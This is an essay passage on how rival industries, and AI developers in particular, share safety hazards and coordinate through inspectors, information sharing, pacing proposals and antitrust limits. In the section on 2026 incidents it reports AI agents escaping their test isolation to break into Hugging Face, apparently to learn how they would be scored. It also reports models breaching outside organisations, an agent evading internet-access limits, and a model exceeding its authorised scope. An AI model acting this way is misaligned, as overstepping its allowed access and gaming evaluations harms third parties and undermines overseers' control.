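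INPO also grades each plant, and the grades affect the price and extent of its insurance. A poorly run plant therefore starts paying for the danger it creates before any accident happens. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the government regulator, thinks insurance explains why the operators acted so fast. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, in effect made them insure each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. If he is right, operators have little real choice about joining, and they were protecting themselves from each other's bills as well as from a shared loss of trust.

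INPO also had the backing of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needed to involve the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because every operator knew that INPO could do so.

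Rees considers INPO a surprising success. The economists Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, also credit it with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. The watchdog group POGO was much less impressed with the system as a whole. Its *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants, although the NRC had declared some of those issues resolved as early as 1978. POGO was mainly criticizing the NRC, but INPO's threats depended on a regulator willing to act. It is also hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to INPO, because it inspected every American plant and there was no uninspected group for comparison.

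### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans already distrusted chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls described by King and Lenox showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

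In October 1989, the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no performance targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but could decide how and by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

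King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

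This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Their results therefore don't show that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they provide no evidence that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. They measured only emissions, and members may have made more progress in other areas, such as preventing accidents.

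Barnett and King asked instead whether the programme protected companies from each other's accidents. They looked at 735 companies with chemical operations and at 92 accidents that killed or injured someone between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far other companies' shares had moved from their expected value after five days.

| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
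|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible |

Over the whole period, the average accident reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%. In the years just after Bhopal, an accident reduced rivals' share prices by almost as much.

The later improvement came from accidents at companies in the programme. Before 1990, an accident at a member of the trade association did more damage to other companies than one at a non-member, and afterwards this extra damage disappeared. Non-members benefited as much as members, so a company could have stayed out and still been protected. The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. They had the most to lose from a bad common reputation, much like the large developer in Varian's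 model that provides all the effort.

Barnett and King think better communication explains why accidents became less damaging to rivals even though members weren't cleaning up any faster. Members gave thousands of plant tours and talked to local officials about risks, and the association helped them respond quickly after accidents. People who already understand a plant's dangers learn less from an accident and have less reason to fear other plants. Barnett and King didn't observe this process directly, and their models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices. They also tested another explanation, that the public had begun to forget Bhopal, and found no clear evidence for it.

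On this reading, the programme repaired the industry's reputation without doing much about its pollution. King and Lenox compare it with a fishermen's union, which can't protect its members unless there are fish in the sea. A trade association, however, can protect its members by changing what people think of them. A shared reputation therefore gives companies a reason to stop blame from spreading, but they can sometimes do that without making anyone safer.

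### What made the difference

INPO sent inspectors, while chemical companies assessed their own compliance. A bad grade from INPO raised an operator's costs, but a chemical company that ignored the codes risked little more than embarrassment in front of its peers. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with such programmes: poor performers join to improve their image, members stop trying once they are in, and other companies free ride. Inspections and penalties address the first two, and the third hardly arises if companies must join to get insurance.

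King and Lenox conclude that an industry probably needs "informed outsiders" who can find out what companies are doing and punish those that cheat. Offshore oil drilling provides some support for this view. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill found that the American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards while also being its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that these standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any company could meet.

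The regulator had based many of its rules on those standards. Between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Different companies' attitudes to safety can't easily explain a gap that large, so the rules probably mattered a lot. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, wanted drillers to have their own version of INPO, but one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

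Regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator had little to gain from trouble at another company's plant. Chemical companies could take each other's customers, and AI developers can too. This competition would make peer inspection harder in AI, since a visiting engineer from a rival would learn commercial secrets along with safety problems.

### The AI incidents of 2026

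Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be working in isolation. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

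Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic may have checked its older tests because of what happened at OpenAI, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table is based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

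| Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | From early August | It couldn't rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | It came after the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until August 28 | It came after the same breach |
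| Anthropic | Cyber tests by outside organisations, and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on August 31 | It came after the breaches by its own models |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it was confident of additional safeguards | An agent got past limits on its internet access during training |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

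The Associated Press instead links the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither company stopped developing AI altogether, and OpenAI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Did anyone punish the whole industry?

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI alone over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed in late September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reports that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach can't have started it, and the inquiry isn't an example of contagion.

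At the end of September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Only one company's models had broken into Hugging Face, but all six companies made the same promises. The agreement was voluntary and couldn't be enforced in court, whereas American regulators approved no new nuclear plants for decades after Three Mile Island.

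Customers don't seem to have left OpenAI or the industry. Press reports put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and close to $70 billion in late September, though the second figure came from unnamed sources. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Nvidia also confirmed in early September that it was buying Hugging Face, the victim, for nearly $13 billion.

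These figures can't rule out a smaller effect in either direction. In a market growing this fast, OpenAI could have lost customers to Anthropic and still reported record revenue. Barnett and King could measure spillovers because chemical companies' shares traded every day, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares that summer. Google and Meta did, but they earn money from so much else that a small loss of trust in AI might not show in their share prices.

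The weak reaction isn't surprising, since nobody appears to have died and most people had no direct contact with the systems involved. That makes it a poor guide to what would happen after a disaster. Before Bhopal, investors also barely marked down other chemical companies after an accident. One company's accident began to hurt the others much more only once people had seen how bad an accident could be. An AI developer could therefore be wrong to treat the weak reaction in 2026 as proof that its rivals' accidents won't hurt it.

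### Why the companies paused

The pauses fit the idea that companies act alone mainly on hazards that others have already traced to them or that they have found in their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work after incidents involving their own systems, and they mainly paused the activities that had gone wrong, such as cyber tests and training with access to tools. Neither is known to have stopped comparable work solely because of a rival's accident.

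Agents that ignore their operators' limits are an early form of loss of control, which in its most extreme form is a shared hazard. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was known, outsiders investigated, and a senator soon asked questions. Much of the damage fell on OpenAI, so apart from the harm to Hugging Face, the breach was largely OpenAI's own hazard. Small accidents can therefore give a developer a business reason to work on a danger it might otherwise leave to its rivals.

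This only works if someone notices the accident and can find out who caused it. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI had records that let it identify its own agents. At Anthropic, about three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure. Companies have much less reason to act alone when, for example, a criminal has used several of their models and nobody can tell which one helped the most.

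Blame for past accidents can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in early August because of what the model might be able to do, and its written policy already called for this kind of precaution. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Unless Meta had an undisclosed incident, it was acting on a danger that nobody had yet traced to it.

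There were ordinary commercial reasons too. A business that lets an agent into its systems needs to know that the agent will stay within its instructions, so the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was a defect in the product as well as a danger to the public. OpenAI was looking for investors and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and another breach could have been expensive for both. The August pauses also put each company at less of a disadvantage than leaving the race would have, because they lasted weeks and the two leading rivals were both holding back some work at around the same time. Some of the decision-makers may simply have thought that going ahead was wrong.

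The public record isn't enough to separate these motives, and it probably overrepresents pauses that follow an incident. A company that has just had to admit to a breach wants people to know that it has stopped the work responsible. A company that delays a model because of a danger nobody else has noticed may prefer not to tell its customers or rivals. Better evidence would be a company that stopped a profitable activity because of a competitor's accident, before finding the same fault in its own models. Nuclear operators did something close to this after Three Mile Island, when they let INPO inspect plants that had never had a serious accident.

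## Which hazards rivals can address together

A hazard suits joint work between AI developers when all of them would lose if the harm happened, each can check that the others are keeping their promises, and working together reveals little that a competitor could use. American nuclear operators were in a similar position, since they had good reason to inspect one another's plants and revealed little by letting visitors look around.

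Few hazards meet all three conditions. Loss of control would hurt every developer, but a developer would have to learn how a rival trains its models to check the rival's precautions against it, and training methods are what the rival most wants to keep secret. Developers can much more easily warn each other about criminals.

Rivals may also find it easy to agree about hazards that hurt only outsiders, but they may agree to neglect them. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to avoid competing over pollution controls. Smog hurt city dwellers, and no carmaker wanted a rival to bring out a cleaner car and force the rest to follow. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In the budget example, an agreement between the two developers likewise left the outsiders' hazard with no effort. Cooperation on such hazards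 needs to include someone who represents the people at risk.

### Five things that help rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same. Each corresponds to a term in a simple calculation. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability t. Write R for its payoff if both hold back, S if it holds back alone, T if it races alone and P if both race. It should hold back when

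tR + (1 − t)S > tT + (1 − t)P

| Factor | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | Raises t |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | Raises R |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Raises S |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival brings little gain | Lowers T |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | Lowers P |

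In the race examples, whether trust could justify holding back depended on how much harm a disaster would do. When a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by 2,000 and a lone racer ran an 8% risk of causing one, a developer's expected payoff was 0 if both held back (R), −160 if only its rival raced (S), −60 if it raced alone (T) and −150 if both raced (P). A developer should then hold back if it sees more than a one in seven chance that its rival will too. When a disaster would reduce each payoff by only 1,000, racing was better however much the developer trusted its rival, because it could expect 20 from racing alone, compared with 0 if both held back.

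In that case the developers need a penalty. Suppose the fine for being caught racing is 100. If the rival is certain to race, a developer does better to hold back once the chance of getting caught exceeds 30%. That threshold falls to 20% if the rival is certain to hold back. Inspection can therefore make up for a lack of trust, provided someone has the power to collect the fine.

Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to improve the odds of cooperation: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to ethical and safety standards. Correcting misconceptions could take the least effort. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A developer that wrongly believes its rival is reckless sets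 t too low and races, which confirms the rival's own suspicions.

### What rivals learn about each other

Openness also carries a risk, because a company that learns how well its rivals are doing may decide to hurry. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies when this happens. In its model, two players trade off safety against performance, and the one that performs better is more likely to win.

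When players reveal their capabilities, those who discover that they are far apart compete less, because the leader is comfortable and the other has little hope, while those who discover that they are close cut corners to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest lead guarantees a win, and public information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues find that this result holds only when a small lead is very decisive. When luck matters more, sharing this information tends to make the race safer.

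Disclosure can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how much a small lead matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers who know nothing about each other run a 30% risk. Half the time, disclosure will show that one is far ahead, and the risk will drop to 10%. The other half of the time, it will show that they are level. If a small lead decides the outcome, level rivals might run a 60% risk, so disclosure raises the average to 35%. If luck matters more and level rivals run a 40% risk, disclosure lowers the average to 25%.

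In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, which Armstrong's model ruled out. This makes the race more dangerous. The player who is behind tends to take fewer precautions, and both are tempted to rely on the other's safety work.

Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI is. The leading companies have overtaken one another several times, which suggests that small leads haven't been decisive so far, though this could change if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Developers can still share a good deal of information without exposing their capabilities. For example, a company can warn its rivals about a new way to bypass safeguards without revealing how good its next model will be.

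### Sharing information about threats

The Frontier Model Forum exists partly to share such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities of frontier AI.

Warnings are particularly useful against criminals who move from one model to another. Suppose the developer of Model A, which has the best safeguards, notices a group asking for help with malware and closes its accounts. The group moves to Model B, where each dangerous request has a 5% chance of success. If the group makes 100 independent attempts, at least one is almost certain to succeed. But if Model A's developer shares what it knows, Model B's developer can recognise the group after the first few requests.

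Model A's developer gives up little by warning a competitor. It saves the competitor some investigation and may have to admit a weakness of its own, but it can expect warnings in return. Warnings about new capabilities are riskier to share because they may reveal what an unreleased model can do.

The arrangement protects only its members. A criminal can still use a model from a company that doesn't belong to the Forum, or download one with open weights. Members also decide for themselves what to report, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a member is withholding anything important.

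OpenAI also used the Forum to report distillation. Companies at risk of being copied share this hazard, but it becomes one-sided once the group includes copiers. American and Chinese companies could warn each other about people trying to make a biological weapon, but American companies would be foolish to explain to a suspected copier how they detect copying.

In November 2025, OpenAI said frontier developers should agree on safety principles and share both safety research and ways to reduce the pressure to race, according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025). OpenAI thought common standards for testing whether developers can control their models could be especially helpful.

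### Evaluators inside rival companies

Developers can learn whether a rival is careful without seeing its secrets if someone they both trust inspects the rival for them. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 12, 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

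Outside evaluators could tell one company that a rival is following its safety rules without revealing how the rival trains its models. They would also see precautions that nobody can judge from a finished product, such as how staff monitor a model during training. Each company can invite them in without an agreement with its rivals.

Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have been less open than they promised. He still calls the commitment excellent, but says full access is expensive and awkward because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. An intermediary reduces this problem but can't remove it, since evaluators may later work for a competitor.

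Amodei compares the evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks bank supervision works because of the threat of serious government penalties, which the comparison leaves out. An evaluator can report a problem at an AI company, but the company can presumably end the arrangement if it dislikes the report. INPO, by contrast, had the regulator behind it and could affect a plant's insurance.

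Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. Neither connection shows that an evaluator will be lenient, but a rival has good reason to prefer an evaluator that Anthropic neither chose nor paid.

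### Proposals to slow down together

Pacing requires much more of rivals, because each would have to give up some progress, believing that the others were doing the same. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

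The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Those who added comments did so in a personal capacity, but Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge matters when each developer would hold back if it expected the others to. A public list of names might change those expectations, which private worries can't do.

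Amodei's September essay went further and called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. The law firm Holland & Knight describes checkpoints as one way to do this. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass safety tests before its developer could continue. Amodei also raised the possibility of limiting the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.

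Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support, but they may have meant different things. Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't protect against a model that escaped during internal testing, and it would make it harder for rivals to judge each other's progress.

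Hassabis's support is consistent with his remark in January that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused. Google DeepMind's safety framework is also partly conditional on competitors doing the same. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the three men as endorsing "variations" of Amodei's proposal.

Amodei published a second part on November 30, with five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. These companies would have to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally or releasing it, and submit to outside tests and audits. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a model much more capable than its predecessors to help build the next generation. Regulators could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without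 a matching improvement in safety.

Anthropic is already trying some of this. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait before a new leading model can do research meant to make its successor more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead during the wait once the company has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and says no incident prompted the delay.

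A waiting period has more effect the faster AI improves itself. Suppose a developer needs a certain number of working days to produce each new generation and stops all work during the wait. The table shows how many generations it could produce in a year.

| Working days per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
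| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If each generation takes 180 days, Anthropic's 14-day experiment slows development very little. If AI cut the work to five days, a 90-day wait per generation would still limit a developer to fewer than four generations a year. In practice, the wait would restrict progress less than this suggests, because older models could keep helping during it and each generation might bring a bigger improvement.

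### OpenAI's common measure

On the same day, OpenAI proposed its own limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company argues that even a perfectly well-behaved system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. It wants the industry to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safeguards and people's abilities improve. Developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

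OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the N words that actually came next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words, but the principle is the same.)

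The measure suits rivals because a company can publish a single number without revealing how it achieved it. OpenAI has begun to publish its own progress, though it calls the figures competitively sensitive. But companies would have to use the same test text and make sure that none of their models had seen it in training. Later training can also make a model much better at a task, such as finding software flaws, without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI therefore wants to use other tests too.

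By Emery and colleagues' reasoning, publishing these figures could calm the race or intensify it. A rival that learns it is a year behind may relax or give up, while one that learns it is a month behind may cancel its next round of testing. OpenAI's proposal would be safer if it also required a company approaching a threshold to prepare its safeguards, whether or not a rival was close.

OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether developers can still monitor their models reliably, because this has become harder as models have improved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on November 22 for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how monitoring would need to improve at each stage, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

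The two companies' proposals overlap a good deal. Both would let developers continue past a threshold once their safeguards had caught up, and neither gives a number for any threshold. The numbers are probably the hardest part to agree on, because each company will know where its next model falls and will prefer a threshold that its rival reaches first.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law protects customers from competitors who agree not to compete, so it treats rivals warning each other about criminals very differently from rivals agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

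| What rivals do together | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks | Usually lawful, if they keep to technical information |
| Carry out safety research | Rule of reason |
| Write a common safety standard | Usually rule of reason, with more suspicion if it shuts out competitors |
| Agree to slow down or limit training | Possibly illegal whatever the reasons |
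| Ask the government for binding limits | Generally lawful |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical and does not reveal competitors' prices or plans. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit the damages companies pay. The law firm Holland & Knight says that this and similar laws protect pacing only partially.

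An agreement to slow down could count as a restriction of output, and safety would be a weak defence. An American engineers' society barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and defended the rule by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, ruling that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1990 it also ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until their fees went up, even though better pay might have improved the service.

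How companies describe and organise their cooperation therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it leaves out the promise to slow down together, which would reassure a developer afraid of falling behind.

Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver from antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before dealing with safety. Both can be right, because developers can give evaluators access, share warnings and publish their progress now, but need the government's help to bind one another to a limit.

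A developer can also slow down on its own and say so publicly. Antitrust law forbids agreements, but not similar decisions that companies reach independently. A public promise to match a careful rival becomes riskier if the companies have discussed it privately first. If Congress imposed the limits, companies would only be obeying the law, and a regulator could collect the fines that make cheating unprofitable.

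### The cartel objection

Some critics think the leading companies really want legal permission to cooperate. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between groups that gain financially from a rule and groups that gain morally, as those two did from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Il Foglio says that in this case the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. The American Conservative has raised a concern close to Gomez's, that the rules will crush new companies that can't afford to comply.

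Il Foglio also questions the evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards, and the newspaper says Amodei doesn't explain how he got from that incident to his forecast that a swarm could seize the internet within a year. The criticism is fair as far as the date goes, but the incident is still evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, because OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to the test and they got out.

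Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares a similar suspicion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and notes that Anthropic is winning that competition. Because its moral concerns and interests can't be fully aligned, he doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. He observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but still didn't delay selling shares in Anthropic.

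Some critics object that governments will enforce the rules, and others object that they won't. The leading companies can't satisfy both groups, but much of the suspicion is about who writes the rules. If a public agency sets the thresholds, publishes its reasons and licenses evaluators that the companies don't choose, Anthropic has less opportunity to exclude competitors or excuse itself.

Some details of Amodei's second essay make it look less self-serving. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. He would also exempt smaller developers, although this helps a new company only until it gets close to the frontier.

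Amodei now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that Amodei's proposals for risk reports and audits are strict enough. He doesn't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't satisfy on paper. A law that made companies write long reports without giving anyone the power to act on them would burden new competitors and do little for safety.

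### Whether anyone could catch a cheat

A joint slowdown also gives each participant a reason to cheat. If each generation of AI takes 30 days of work, a developer that secretly ignored a 90-day wait between generations could produce 12 a year while its rivals produced three. If each generation takes 180 days of work, cheating would gain the developer less than one extra generation a year. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest when AI is improving fastest, which is also when the public most needs everyone to comply.

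The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* makes this objection by comparing AI with nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. SALT, the arms talks Amodei offers as a model for limiting AI self-improvement, capped missiles that satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

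The comparison weakens the case for a treaty much more than the case for an American law. Evaluators who work inside a company can read its records and talk to its engineers. Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive training run on computers few people can use, which should also make it easier to establish who used a new model and for what. Employees can also report violations, and more than a thousand have already shown that they care about pacing.

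Evaluators would still have to decide what counts as a violation. Anthropic's 14-day wait allows safety research, some of which also makes models more capable. A company under pressure could call almost anything safety research. In its September figures, Anthropic classified work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. A law could use the same rule to decide what a new model may do during the wait.

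Inspections do not solve the problem of developers outside the agreement, which have made no commitments to break. The agreement can still slow the leading developers, and those outside it need time to catch up. But the longer the slowdown lasts, the more likely it is that the most careless developer is also the most advanced. This is why Amodei prefers a law that covers every American frontier company, and why the proposals eventually have to address China.

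### What rival states could share

Amodei thinks the United States and its adversaries could agree most easily to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI self-improvement, and hardest to agree on a complete pause. This order fits the conditions for joint work fairly closely. Neither side wants terrorists to have a new disease, and neither has to reveal much to agree to a ban. A speed limit would require each to let the other see inside its most valuable data centres.

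In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues asked whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They found that these risks vary by research area and concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable for cooperation.

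Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, ideally without seeing the model. Rivals have a special reason to develop verification methods together, because neither would trust equipment the other built alone. But working together could also show each side where the other's hardware is vulnerable. Protocols are agreed procedures for tasks such as handling a dangerous model or reporting an accident, and they can be useful without containing secrets. By contrast, a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may have to include some of the knowledge it is testing for.

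Nuclear history, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), suggests that whether rivals help each other with safety depends as much on the technology as on goodwill. From the early 1960s the United States fitted some of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that require a code. American officials let the Soviet Union know about the idea because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. But when China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States refused. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its weapons, but held back its most sensitive technology.

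Ding argues that simple safety technologies are easier to share with a rival than complex ones. An official can explain a general idea in a speech, but a complex device may work only if engineers from both countries spend a long time together discussing the weapon it protects, which takes trust and exposes secrets. By the same reasoning, advice to keep dangerous AI tests off the internet should be easier to share than a monitoring system built into one company's training methods. Each government might therefore start by publishing what it has learned from accidents and leave the other to build its own safeguards.

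The United States and China have made a modest start. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel suits rivals well. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, both countries would be safer if Beijing quickly learned that the attack was an accident. Reporting the accident would reveal little about how the agents worked, though Beijing could not easily check whether the report was true.

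Agreement on pacing looks much further away. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold China back. Their suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the two countries cooperate on safety. He replies that authoritarian states must not get ahead, and that America would lose little of its advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

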